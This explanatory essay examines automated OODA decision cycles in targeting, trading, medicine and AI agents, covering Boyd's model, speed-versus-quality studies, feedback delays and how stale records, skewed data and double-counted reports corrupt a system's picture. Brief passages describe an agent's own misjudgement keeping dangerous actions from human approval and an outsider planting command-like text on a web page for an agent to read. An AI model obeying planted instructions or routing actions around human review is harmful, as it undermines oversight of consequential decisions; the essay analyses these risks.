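# Automated decision cycles and how errors spread through them

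## What a decision cycle is and which parts of it machines now run

A decision cycle is the repeated sequence in which a person, an organisation or a machine observes a situation, makes sense of it, chooses what to do and acts. A nurse caring for a diabetic patient goes through this cycle several times a day. Suppose the nurse measures the patient's blood sugar at 14 millimoles per litre, which is high. To interpret the reading, the nurse needs to know when the patient last ate. If it was an hour ago, the level will probably fall without help, but if it was six hours ago, the last dose of insulin was probably too small. The nurse checks the chart, concludes that the dose was too small, chooses a top-up that the doctor's orders allow, injects it, and measures again two hours later.

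The four stages are usually called observe, orient, decide and act, or the OODA loop, names that come from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel. Observation gathers data. Orientation combines the data with stored knowledge, assumptions and goals into an account of the situation, the *picture* (here, "the last dose was too small"). The decision picks a response to the picture, and the action changes the world that the next observation will measure. If the picture is wrong, the later stages can do harm even when they are carried out well. For example, a carefully chosen and correctly injected dose still harms a patient whose blood sugar was about to fall anyway.

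Software now runs some or all of these stages in military targeting, trading, policing and medicine. It also does so in AI agents, which are language models that use tools repeatedly and choose each step based on the results of the last. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, writes that in older fighter jets technology sped up observing and acting, while the pilot still did the orienting and deciding. Software that does much of the orienting is more recent.

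### Boyd's loop and the short version of it

Boyd flew F-86 fighters in the Korean War and noticed, as Raska recounts, that pilots who got through the stages faster than their opponents had a decisive edge. The popular version of the loop keeps roughly that idea, with four stages drawn in a circle and the advice to go through them quickly. Over two decades, Boyd developed a different account in his own texts.

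Boyd's 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation" does not mention the loop, as a reader points out in a comment under *Bookends* (2016), a post on a website about Boyd's work. In an interview the next year, Boyd spoke only of an opponent's abilities to observe, decide and act, and he added orientation over the following years. But the essay did give a reason for having an orientation stage. It drew on Gödel's proof in logic, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics. Boyd concluded from them that nobody can determine the character of a system from within it, according to a later slide reproduced in Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025). The borrowing is loose, since Gödel's theorem is about formal arithmetic, but the practical conclusion does not depend on it. People have to check their ideas against something outside those ideas, and when the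 two stop matching, take the ideas apart, which Boyd called *analysis*, and build new ones, which he called *synthesis*.

Boyd first defined the OODA loop on paper in his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing" (1995). Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic, recalls in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) that the phrase "OODA loop" appeared by itself on only five of 319 earlier slides, never with a definition. Boyd and Richards argued mainly about the arrows inside the orientation box.

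Air University's *Errata* to its edition of the briefings shows the finished diagram. Observation takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and feedback from earlier steps, and feeds forward into orientation. Orientation has five elements, all connected to one another: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis. It feeds forward into decision, also labeled "hypothesis", which leads to action, also labeled "test". Each action therefore tests the understanding behind it, and its result flows back to observation. The nurse's second measurement provides this feedback. If the blood sugar has not changed, the explanation was probably wrong.

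*The OODA Loop and Lean* describes two more arrows, labeled "implicit guidance and control", that run directly from orientation, one to observation and one to action. These arrows are the main thing the four-step version leaves out.

The arrow to observation means that people look for what their present picture makes relevant. A nurse who is already sure that the insulin dose is to blame for a patient's high blood sugar will check the dosing record, and may never ask whether the patient has started on steroids, which also raise it. The arrow to action means that a trained person can recognise a situation and respond without making an explicit decision. Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* labels this path "Using Repertoire" and contrasts it with the path through an explicit decision. Anyone who supervises a cycle by putting a check at the decision stage will therefore see evidence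 that orientation has already filtered, and will miss any actions that bypass that stage.

How bad a misreading is the simple circle? The abstract of Richards's paper *Boyd’s OODA Loop* calls it a popular misconception that bears little resemblance to the one sketch Boyd drew. That seems a little hard on the people who hold it. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd himself was still describing a linear sequence in 1989, and Brown and Osinga, who dislike the reading that reduces everything to speed, grant that it is "not incorrect" and that Boyd often suggested as much. Their complaint is that it holds at best for small-scale tactics, and that speed is of little use to someone who misinterprets events. The four-step circle looks more like an early draft of Boyd's idea than a corruption of it. (Whether a faster cycle really gives better decisions is a separate question, and partly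 an empirical one.)

Boyd called his diagram a "sketch", and it is best to treat it as a vocabulary for saying where in a process something happened. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. Under that scheme, a misinterpretation has to count as either distorted sensing or corrupted processing within decision-making. Three functions are enough for a thermostat, which has almost nothing to interpret. A separate stage for interpretation is useful when the interpretation rests on a large store of earlier knowledge, much of it assembled by other people for other purposes.

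### What orientation consists of

A 1987 briefing by Boyd, now online as *organic design keynote* (2026), describes orientation as a continuing process of cross-referencing in which a person projects, correlates and rejects impressions. Genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experiences and unfolding circumstances shape that process, and it shapes them in turn. The nurse interprets the reading of 14 in light of professional training, the ward's habits, the memory of a similar patient last month, and the information on today's chart.

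Software has no upbringing, but most of the list has a counterpart:

- *Training data* stand in for experience. They also carry, at second hand, the culture of the people who produced them.
- *Stored records* are the databases, maps and files that the system consults.
- *Instructions and goals* do the work of doctrine or a doctor's orders.
- *Working memory* holds the current case. In a language model this is the context, the text that the model processes at the present step.

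Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, call a model's worldview its orientation, and note that outsiders can influence it months before anyone deploys the model. A modern agent's orientation also draws on several sources. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes the language model as the kernel of a control loop, with external memory, search, planning and monitoring around it. One company may have chosen the training data while another keeps the records and a third writes the instructions, so no single person has reviewed everything that shapes the agent's orientation.

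One large difference from Boyd's diagram is how new information affects earlier learning. In his diagram, every element of orientation connects to every other, so new information can alter what a person has learned from experience. In the usual deployed language model, the result of an action reaches the working memory and perhaps the stored records, but the trained parameters (the numbers that store what the model learned in training) don't change until somebody retrains the model. An agent can therefore correct a mistake within one task and repeat it in the next.

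It can also be hard to find the picture at all. *From State to Action* (2026) writes one step of an ordinary tool-using agent as

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, T)

where hₜ is the history up to turn t (the user's messages, the agent's own outputs and the results that came back), T is the library of available tools, π is the trained model, and aₜ is the next output, either a tool call or a reply. The symbol ~ means that the model draws the output from a probability distribution. History goes in and an action comes out. Whatever orientation took place is somewhere inside π, and there is no intermediate object for a person to inspect.

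The paper's alternative, OODA-Tool, makes the agent produce three intermediate states before it acts: a record of what it has observed, a "readiness state" from the orient stage, and a structure for the action. If the readiness state calls for clarification, the decide stage cannot authorise a tool call. Suppose a customer with two bookings writes "cancel my booking". An agent without these intermediate states might call the cancellation tool on one of them without asking. With OODA-Tool, the agent has to ask which booking the customer means if the orient stage has registered the ambiguity. The orient stage could still overlook the second booking, but a person or another program can check the intermediate states.

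### Three systems, stage by stage

A *human in the loop* must approve each action. For example, an insulin pump calculates a dose but doesn't give it until a nurse presses a button. A *human on the loop* watches and can intervene, as when the pump gives the dose by itself and the nurse can stop it.

| | Targeting support system | Trading program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Software collects drone video, intercepted calls and movement data | Software reads prices and orders from the exchange | Software passes the model a request, files and the last tool's result |
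| Orient | Software scores people or buildings; analysts may add their own reading | Software updates an estimate of the price and a count of its holdings | The model interprets the material in the light of its training and instructions |
| Decide | Software ranks the options and a person approves one | Software applies a rule that people wrote earlier | The model picks the next tool call, or stops |
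| Act | Armed forces carry out the strike | Software sends the order | Software runs the tool |
| Person | In the loop | On the loop | On the loop, or in it for selected actions |

The targeting column describes a *decision support system*, software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives two Israeli examples, Lavender and Gospel. Much of the public information about them comes from journalists' reports. Lavender is a database that gives each person in it a risk score based on call patterns, messaging data, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the highest scores for possible lethal action. Gospel does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Israel says that a human operator must always approve a strike, and has likened the software to a glorified Excel sheet.

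Both statements could be true even if the software does most of the orientation. A person or a training process has already made frequent changes of address count towards suspicion, although families fleeing a bombardment also move often. The operator who approves the strike receives the result as a name and a rank. Formal authority over the decision is therefore a poor guide to who or what interpreted the information behind it.

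Military systems vary widely in how far along the decision cycle they go. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) places the US Army's TITAN ground stations in the observe and orient stages because they gather and display battlefield data. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to build AI agents for joint planning and wargaming, goes further towards the decision. Autonomous weapon systems carry out the whole cycle. Wood and colleagues define them as systems that select and engage targets without human input at the time, and point out that simple ones, such as missiles that home in on radar, have existed for decades.

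In trading, software has long run the whole cycle. For example, a program may earn money by offering to buy a share slightly below its estimated price and to sell slightly above it. With an estimate of $50.00, it offers to buy at $49.99 and to sell at $50.01. If a large sale then causes the program to lower its estimate to $49.96, it cancels both offers and posts new ones at $49.95 and $49.97. This can take less than a thousandth of a second, so a person cannot approve each order. Instead, people write the pricing rule and set limits beforehand (say, never hold more than 10,000 shares), and someone watching the screen can switch the program off afterwards. In Brown and Osinga's account, Boyd pictured armies in a similar way, with small units running quick cycles inside the slower, larger cycles of their headquarters. Here the trading desk is the headquarters, and it may review the limits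 once a day while the program completes many thousands of cycles.

That program's orientation covers only one price and one count of shares, whereas an AI agent's can cover almost anything. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) reduces an agent to a model that runs tools in a loop until it meets a stop condition. An agent asked to repair a program that fails a test reads the error message, infers that a date function is at fault, edits the function, runs the test again and reads the new result. Much of what it observes at each turn results from its own previous step, and it interprets what it sees on the assumption that the date function was the problem.

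The person's role varies between agents, and even within a single task. *IntAgent* (2026), a design for an agent that manages telecommunications networks, builds a plan from its instructions and the user's stated intent, carries out the steps through tool calls, and asks for human approval before critical actions. A person is in the loop for those actions, and at most on the loop for the rest. This seems a sensible use of human attention, but if the model itself sorts actions into critical and routine, a wrong picture of the situation can also keep a dangerous action from reaching the person.

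### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are often treated as the same thing in everyday speech. A *fault* is the cause of a wrong state, an *error* is the wrong state itself, and a *failure* is the harm or broken service that results. On the ward, a damp test strip is the fault. The error is the reading of 14 in the patient's chart when the true value is 7. The failure is the patient's collapse after an unnecessary dose of insulin.

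None of these always leads to the next. A damp strip that stays in the box produces no error, and a false 14 does no harm if the nurse repeats the test before injecting. But a false 14 can also stay in the chart for a week and then mislead a doctor who never saw the strip. The fault is gone by then, and replacing the box of strips will not correct the chart.

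## Whether a faster cycle gives better decisions

*Cycle time* is the time from an observation to the action based on it. A nurse who acts faster on a false chart reading gives the wrong dose sooner, but taking three hours to act on a true reading is also a problem, because the patient's blood sugar has changed by then. Military writers have mostly worried about being too slow. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) quotes General Charles Krulak, who credited Boyd with teaching officers about "using time as an ally".

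### Where automation saves time

Software can save time at every stage. Raska's examples include programs that search Pléiades Neo satellite images for changes to infrastructure, a job that once took analysts hours, and a Singaporean command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. Another example is networked missile defences, which remove much of the delay that human reactions and chains of command used to add.

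Automation speeds up some stages of a decision cycle more than others, which puts pressure on the stages that are still slow. Suppose a targeting team needs 60 minutes to collect data, 120 to interpret them, 30 to review the proposed strike and 30 to carry it out, four hours in all. Software then cuts collection to one minute and interpretation to two. The cycle now takes 63 minutes, and the review takes up almost half of it, up from an eighth. Anyone who wants a still shorter cycle will look to the review next, because cutting it to five minutes would save 25 minutes, while making the software ten times faster again would save less than three.

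The number of decisions also puts pressure on human reviewers. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 21 people working for all 24 hours. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep such decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

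Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, propose moving people out of the middle of the cycle. Machines would observe, orient and act within limits set by a commander, and would sample the situation more often than they do now. A person would still make the decision, because they think greater speed doesn't justify giving up accountability for the use of force. This limit is reasonable, but if the person takes half an hour to decide, the cycle still takes at least half an hour.

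### Four premises

The argument for shortening the cycle anyway has four premises:

1. The situation changes during the cycle.
2. A shorter cycle acts on fresher information.
3. The quality of each decision does not fall too far.
4. Feedback arrives in time to correct mistakes.

Air defence meets all four conditions, and few other uses of automation are as well suited to a faster cycle. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first appears on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in 67 seconds. The radar keeps measuring its position, physics limits where it can go next, and the crew can see within seconds of firing whether the interceptor hit.

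### When the situation changes during the cycle

Computer networks under attack also change quickly. If an intruder's program spreads from each infected computer to one more every ten minutes, one infected computer becomes 64 within an hour. Software that disconnects the first computer within a minute prevents the other 63 infections.

Experiments can measure how much delay harms an AI agent's performance by pausing the task while the agent decides. For *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small video games, including one that involves entering a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused for each of its moves. The designers had removed shortcuts, such as a brake that stops the moving parts, so these results are for tasks in which delay was bound to hurt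 performance.

Delay can also do damage that the usual measure of success misses. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, had eight models steer a robot through crowded simulated streets. The robot reached its destination on 91% of trips when the world paused for the model to think and on 94% when it kept moving, but collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was still choosing an action. (The instructions differed slightly between the two conditions, since the models were told whether the world would wait, but that can hardly explain a twelvefold rise.)

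Many decisions concern situations that hardly change, so a faster cycle may not improve them. A bail decision, for example, depends largely on a criminal record that will be the same tomorrow. Taking another day to think is little burden on the court, though the defendant may spend the night in jail. Even against a moving opponent, the earliest moment to act may not be the best one. Daniels (2021) argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that a force can run through its own loop so fast that it loses touch with what the adversary is doing, and would do better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage. But waiting is also risky because, as Murray and colleagues note in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (2026), the chance to act on an observation may pass before a slow decision is ready.

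### How old the picture is

Does a shorter cycle act on fresher information? It depends on where the age of the information comes from. At the moment of action,

age of the picture = age of the stored facts when the cycle began + cycle time.

If a decision cycle shrinks from six hours to six minutes, a drone image that was five minutes old at the start will be 11 minutes old at the moment of action, instead of 6 hours 5 minutes. The age of a record of a building's use, last confirmed three years before the start, falls only from 26,286 hours to 26,280.1, or about 0.02%.

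An old record causes errors only if the fact it describes has changed. If one building in twenty changes its use each year, about 14% of three-year-old records will be wrong. The six-hour cycle adds roughly 0.003 percentage points to that, so a faster cycle would prevent almost none of these errors. Accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, mention an outdated target record, and faster processing does not update such a record unless somebody checks it.

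Most pictures of a situation combine facts of different ages. The main concern is the oldest fact that the action depends on and that could have changed. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, recommends reporting the age of the observation behind each action, from its capture until the action takes effect. This is better than reporting only the model's response time because it includes communication and queueing delays. If an agent also relies on stored records, the age of each record should be counted from when someone last confirmed it.

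Observing as often as possible does not guarantee the freshest data. *Update or Wait* (Sun, Uysal-Biyikoglu and colleagues, 2016) showed that a sender that transmits a new update as soon as the last one arrives can leave the receiver with older information, on average, than a sender that sometimes waits. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey, gives an example in which the average age is 2 seconds without waiting and 1.85 seconds with a half-second wait. Those figures fit deliveries that take 0, 0, 2 and 2 seconds in a repeating pattern. Without a wait, the sender uses both instant deliveries at the same moment, so the second adds nothing. Waiting half a second after each instant delivery spreads the updates out. The gain is small in this example, but it can be much larger when a few deliveries take very long.

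### What quick decisions cost in quality

Speed is easiest to defend when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. If software wrongly disconnects a laptop, an employee loses perhaps an hour's work, which is a reasonable risk when the aim is to stop an infection that doubles every ten minutes. Speed is harder to defend in launching missiles, because a mistaken launch does far more harm and cannot be undone as easily.

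In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much quality a system can give up for speed. They stored more and more of a language model's layers at 4-bit instead of 8-bit precision, which makes the model faster but less accurate. One model traded stocks in a simulation, and a smaller one played the fighting game Street Fighter against a slower version of itself.

| Share of layers in 4 bits | Trading: response time | Trading: daily yield | Street Fighter: response time | Street Fighter: win rate |
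|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0% | 153 ms | 0% |

In both tasks, a small increase in speed improved the result, but a further small increase ruined it. A weaker trading model did even worse, losing 3.3% a day at 619 milliseconds and 12.9% a day at 394 milliseconds. The simulation covered two shares on a single day, and its rules gave faster traders better prices, so some benefit from speed was built in. The collapse at the highest speeds is therefore more informative than the exact speed at which results peaked.

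Deciding faster lowers quality only slightly for many single decisions. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) compared ordinary language models with fast models that return probabilities without writing out reasoning. Jev, a fast model, answered 72.6% of questions correctly, taking about a third of a second each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered 71.2% correctly at 1.3 seconds each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, got 81.1% at 2.3 seconds. The gap between the fast models and Opus was wider in forecasting, where the best fast model scored 48.3% and Opus scored 61.6%.

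Accuracy on single decisions is a poor guide to success on a whole task, though. Three of the models each picked the right next step 67.8% of the time, yet they completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of the tasks in which each step changed the next situation. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate, which would mean that a small loss of quality per decision can do far more harm over a long series of decisions.

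More reasoning can make a robot's trips more dangerous even when it slightly improves the decisions. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort, collisions during the robot's own movements fell from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but collisions during the pauses for reasoning rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

Before speeding up a system, it helps to know whether it fails because its decisions come late or because they are bad. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a scripted player of a shooting game. They also made the script wait as long as the model needed before each move. On one computer, waiting alone lowered the script's shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and the model lost another 6.3 to 8.6 points through worse decisions. On another computer, waiting did not lower accuracy,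 but the model still lost 5.6 points through its decisions. Faster hardware would therefore have helped only on the first computer, which kept falling behind the game.

Some designs work at more than one speed. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), one process plans continuously while a quicker one acts on the latest observation and whatever part of the plan is ready. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in Aggarwal and Welleck's games when it was allowed to write code. It wrote small programs that found and clicked the moving keys within 200 milliseconds, and its pass rate rose from 9% to 31%.

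### Actions before the first correction

A fast cycle can repeat a mistake many times before anyone learns of it. The *feedback delay* is the time from an action to the moment its result can correct the picture. If the system takes one action per cycle without pausing, then

actions before the first correction = feedback delay ÷ cycle time.

When feedback takes 24 hours to arrive, a system that acts once every ten minutes takes 144 actions before the first correction, while one that acts every minute takes 1,440. If a fault in the system's picture of the situation spoils one action in fifty, the faster cycle raises the number of spoiled actions from about 3 to about 29. For the faster system to take only 144 actions before the first correction, feedback would have to arrive within 2 hours and 24 minutes.

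The formula overstates the danger when there is little to do. A system with only 100 cases to handle cannot take 1,440 actions, and speeding it up only makes the same mistakes happen sooner. The formula also shows why some fast systems are fairly safe. A coding agent that runs a test after every edit may get feedback in seconds, though the test has to check the right thing. In war, the equivalent check can be slow. A radar can show at once that a missile hit a building, but it may take days to learn who was inside. At the pace of the first day in Iran, a fault that took 24 hours to detect could have affected about 1,000 targets.

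Kane and Chaudhry see a similar gap in how the Pentagon acquires its models. The Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, but its capacity to evaluate them has not grown to match. It may therefore discover a flaw in a model only after many offices have started using that model.

Feedback can also arrive on time without correcting the error. In Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026), the psychologist Brandt Smith describes a unit whose targeting process works well at first. Its analysts ask fewer questions because fewer seem necessary. The enemy then changes its behaviour, and strikes on supposedly important targets stop producing results. The analysts adjust thresholds and collect more data, but they don't ask whether the pattern they are tracking still means what it used to. The resulting "orientation collapse" looks sudden,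 but the analysts' understanding of the situation has been getting less accurate for some time.

Past success lengthens the wait for a correction. If the first contrary results arrive after a day but the analysts question their assumptions only after two weeks, a system that acts once a minute can take 20,160 actions before then instead of 1,440. Smith illustrates this with a simulation in which agents keep using a once successful strategy after their environment changes. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but evidence from real cases is needed to establish how common it is.

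Smith's remedy is a review that starts when things are going well. The team states its current model of the situation and at least one rival, and says under what conditions each would fail. It looks for anomalies it has been ignoring and has critics attack its conclusions. The team may increase the system's speed or autonomy only after these steps. The review is useful mainly for its timing, since organisations usually hold such reviews after a failure.

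### From a loop to "predict-act"

Sam White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that the pursuit of speed is replacing the loop with something else. White describes three stages:

- *Recognise, decide, act.* Software merges observation and orientation into one step. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines data from its radar, cameras and communication links into a single view on the pilot's visor.
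- *Anticipate, decide, act.* Software forecasts what an opponent will do next. An AI-controlled test aircraft, the X-62A, positioned itself for human pilots' manoeuvres before they made them.
- *Predict, act.* Software calculates one outcome and a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a preset threshold. People choose the threshold beforehand and make no decision at the time.

According to White, Phalanx guns and the Iron Dome system already work this way, as do Ukrainian drones that steer themselves to the target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. White compares the result to an arrow because it is fast and goes only one way, whereas the loop corrected itself through feedback. An enemy could feed false signals to such a system, a model trained on past events could fail in unprecedented ones, and two automated forces could trigger each other's responses, much as trading programs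 did in the Flash Crash of 2010.

White's examples are strongest for air defence, where the task is to predict a flight path. For larger operations, White points to software that proposes courses of action with confidence levels. A commander can still reject these proposals, so the shift to predict-act is much less advanced there.

Under the proposed safeguards, people would set the rules before the automated cycle starts. Commanders would demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting. Automated "circuit-breakers" would warn them of possible deception, and the default response to uncertainty would be defensive action or none. Special teams would try to fool the system, and random audits would require staff to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

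A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the confidence scores, however. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one model, Gemma-4-31B, gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 99.9% on 87% of questions, though its overall accuracy was 73.9%. A commander who required 99.9% confidence from that model would have stopped only 13% of its answers.

A reader commenting beneath White's essay objects to the first stage, arguing that a fused display gives people better-organised observations but may bypass orientation in Boyd's full sense. The reader makes a similar point about the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts, which White cites. Klein's experts recognise patterns quickly, but they also notice when something expected is missing, imagine how a plan might fail, and construct a causal story. Software that classifies patterns does only the first of these.

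"Bypass" is perhaps too strong, since software that labels a vehicle as hostile has produced a picture of the situation. But much of the orientation behind that label happened earlier, when people chose the training data and the categories. Those choices, like other stored facts, go out of date if nobody revisits them. The reply calls confidence "calcified history" and therefore recommends short pauses in which people consider whether a label is a fact or a probability, and which single piece of evidence would most change their assessment. Such a pause would fit easily into a day-long planning cycle, but it is hard to fit into the last 67 seconds of a missile's flight.

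### From a dogfight to a strategy

Daniels doubts that the loop applies to strategy at all. In a dogfight, two pilots with similar aircraft respond to a limited number of inputs. A war involves many people and organisations whose loops run at different speeds and depend on one another, and a bad observation can enter at any connection. The other side may also have different information and reason differently, so "outpacing" its loop can be a misleading goal.

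Boyd extended the idea to strategy, but speed was only part of it. Raska recounts that Boyd wanted to disrupt the adversary's orientation, and Price adds that doubt alone can slow an opponent's decisions. A side can therefore gain relative speed without shortening its own cycle. Raska also reports a proposed alternative for strategy, with four steps: discovery, design, decision, and dissemination with monitoring. It puts more emphasis on understanding the adversary and reframing the problem, which a side racing for speed tends to neglect.

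Strategy also differs from a dogfight because the aim is often to let the opponent back down. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND in which machine speed led to quicker escalation, and the machines responded to signals of de-escalation less well than people might. One wargame is thin evidence, but such signals can take longer to appear than a machine takes to act. If a government recalls its ships and their turn becomes visible only after twelve hours, an opponent with a one-minute cycle can act 720 times before seeing it.

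## How errors and bias enter when a system forms its picture of a situation

When a government recalls its ships to calm a crisis, the other side can still make a mistake. Its radar may miss the turn, which is an error of observation. Its analysts may see the turn but take it for a move to attack from another direction, which is an error of orientation. Or they may understand that the ships are going home, and the commander may open fire anyway, which is an error of decision. These errors need different repairs, and a better radar helps only with the first.

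### Telling the errors apart

Two questions separate these errors:

1. Given a correct reading, does the picture change?
2. Given a correct picture, does the action change?

Suppose someone corrects the false blood sugar reading of 14 in the patient's chart to the true value of 7. If the nurse now concludes that the patient needs no extra insulin, the reading was the only problem. If the nurse still thinks the last dose was too small, perhaps because the patient's blood sugar has been high all week and the 7 looks like a meter error, the error is in orientation. If a doctor tells the nurse that the patient's blood sugar is normal, and the nurse accepts this but injects anyway because the schedule lists an injection at six, the error is in the decision.

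The questions show where a correction works, which isn't always where the error began. *Vulnerabilities to Cognitive Biases in the OODA Loop Process* (Rieger, 2021) assigns well-known human biases to the stages of the cycle, and places confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, mainly at observation. For the nurse who never asks about steroids, seeing the prescription would correct the picture, so the questions would point to observation, even though an earlier picture had guided what the nurse looked for.

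Rieger's examples of bias in orientation include anchoring, in which people judge later information against the first figure they saw. A $100 shirt seems cheap to someone who has just read that the regular price is $200. The examples for decision include the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with a plan because they have already put so much into it. Rieger takes these biases from the psychological literature and reasons about where each would occur, but does not measure how often they occur in real decision cycles.

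Researchers can restart a language model from any point in its record, change one line and watch what it does next. Rerunning a person's decision is difficult because a nurse, for example, cannot forget the right answer after seeing it. Two investigations of AI agents in 2026 restarted models this way, and they are unusually good tests of the three categories.

### Routes into the picture

A system's picture of a situation can be wrong even when every new reading is right, because the stored information may be out of date. A satellite may photograph a building perfectly while the database still lists it as a barracks, although a clinic has since moved in. The missing fact may also be up to date but stored in another system. Suppose the pharmacy's system lists a patient's new steroids, which can raise blood sugar, but the ward's chart does not. The nurse will blame the insulin dose for the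 patient's high blood sugar, and checking each system separately would find no error.

Machine learning adds errors that come from its training examples. People label these examples, and a label may measure something other than what its name suggests. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and trains a program to predict whose care will cost the most. People who cannot get to a doctor have low costs, so the program ranks them as healthy even if it predicts costs accurately.

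Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted strike, includes a military example of this problem. Software scores each resident of a town from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of belonging to the enemy army, and treats anyone who scores seven or more as a member. A man called Christo scores seven, partly because about 30% of his Facebook connections belong to that army. But his connections only show whom he knows, and a barber in a garrison town would score high too. The story is not evidence about any real system, though the Lavender database reportedly also uses social media connections.

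Skewed data can make such a score look much better than it is. Suppose the developers train and test the program on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians. In a test on 100 of each, it flags 90 of the soldiers and 5 of the civilians, so about 95% of its flags are right. Then an army uses it in a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are soldiers. It again flags 90 soldiers, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 civilians, so only about 15% of its flags are right. The program's error rates are the same as in the test, but the share of correct flags falls because the town has 99 civilians for every soldier.

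Training data can also contain too little of something, such as a regional dialect. In the Airwars story, the software translates a text message in one such dialect as "launching soon", which could refer to a new shop or a rocket. The analyst on duty cannot read the original.

Other errors arise when reports are copied and summarized. One intercepted call may appear in an intelligence summary, an ally's report and a database entry, and look like three sources. Summaries also drop details that would show how weak a claim is. "One informant thinks the building may hold weapons" becomes "the building holds weapons", and the next reader has no reason to doubt it. AI agents face this problem on long tasks, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and has to replace the record of its earlier work with a summary.

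A system's instructions may contain a wrong premise. For example, a ward's protocol might assume that every patient has eaten breakfast, and a nurse who follows it will misread a patient who hasn't. An outsider can also plant content for the system to find, such as a false statement or a sentence worded as a command on a web page that an agent reads while researching something else.

### The report that never arrives and the report that arrives three times

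Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a single report can matter. It is easiest to use with odds. Suppose a database entry justifies odds of 99 to 1 that a site is military, which is a probability of 99%. A drone operator then reports ambulances at the gate. The strength of this report is its *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable such a report is if the site is civilian than if it is military. For evidence against the site being military,

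new odds = old odds ÷ likelihood ratio.

With a ratio of 20, the odds fall to 4.95 to 1, a probability of 83%. Suppose a health ministry's list names the site as a clinic, and that this report is as strong as the drone operator's and independent of it. The odds then fall to about 0.25 to 1, a probability of 20%.

A commander who strikes at anything above 80% will therefore strike after one contrary report and hold back after two. If the ministry's list is in a system that the targeting software cannot search, the software calculates 83% without an arithmetic error. The person reviewing the strike sees a site that is probably military, and nothing on the screen shows that a second report exists.

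This multiplication works only if the reports are independent, meaning that once we know what the site really is, learning that one report has come in doesn't make the other any more or less likely. Copies of one report fail this condition completely. Suppose an informant's report is five times as likely if the site is military as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, the report should raise the probability that the site is military to 83%. Software that receives the report through three channels and counts it as three sources will multiply 5 by 5 by 5, get a ratio of 125, and arrive at a probability of 99.2%.

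Some reports should not change the system's estimate. For example, if trucks visit clinics and barracks equally often, a report of a truck at a building has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds that the building is a barracks unchanged.

### Overconfidence

Overconfidence in an old picture also raises the amount of evidence needed to change it. If the old database entry had justified starting odds of only 9 to 1, the drone operator's report would have been enough by itself, lowering the probability from 90% to 31%.

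A tracking filter shows how slow the change can be. This is a program that keeps a running estimate of something, such as the position of a vehicle, and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (reading − old estimate).

The gain is a number between 0 and 1. With a gain of 0.5, one reading closes half of the gap between the estimate and the truth. With a gain of 0.01, each reading closes only 1% of the remaining gap, so it takes about 69 readings to halve the gap, because 0.99 to the power of 69 is about 0.5. At that gain, if the vehicle is two kilometres from the filter's estimate and a reading comes in every ten seconds, the estimate will still be off by a kilometre after eleven and a half minutes.

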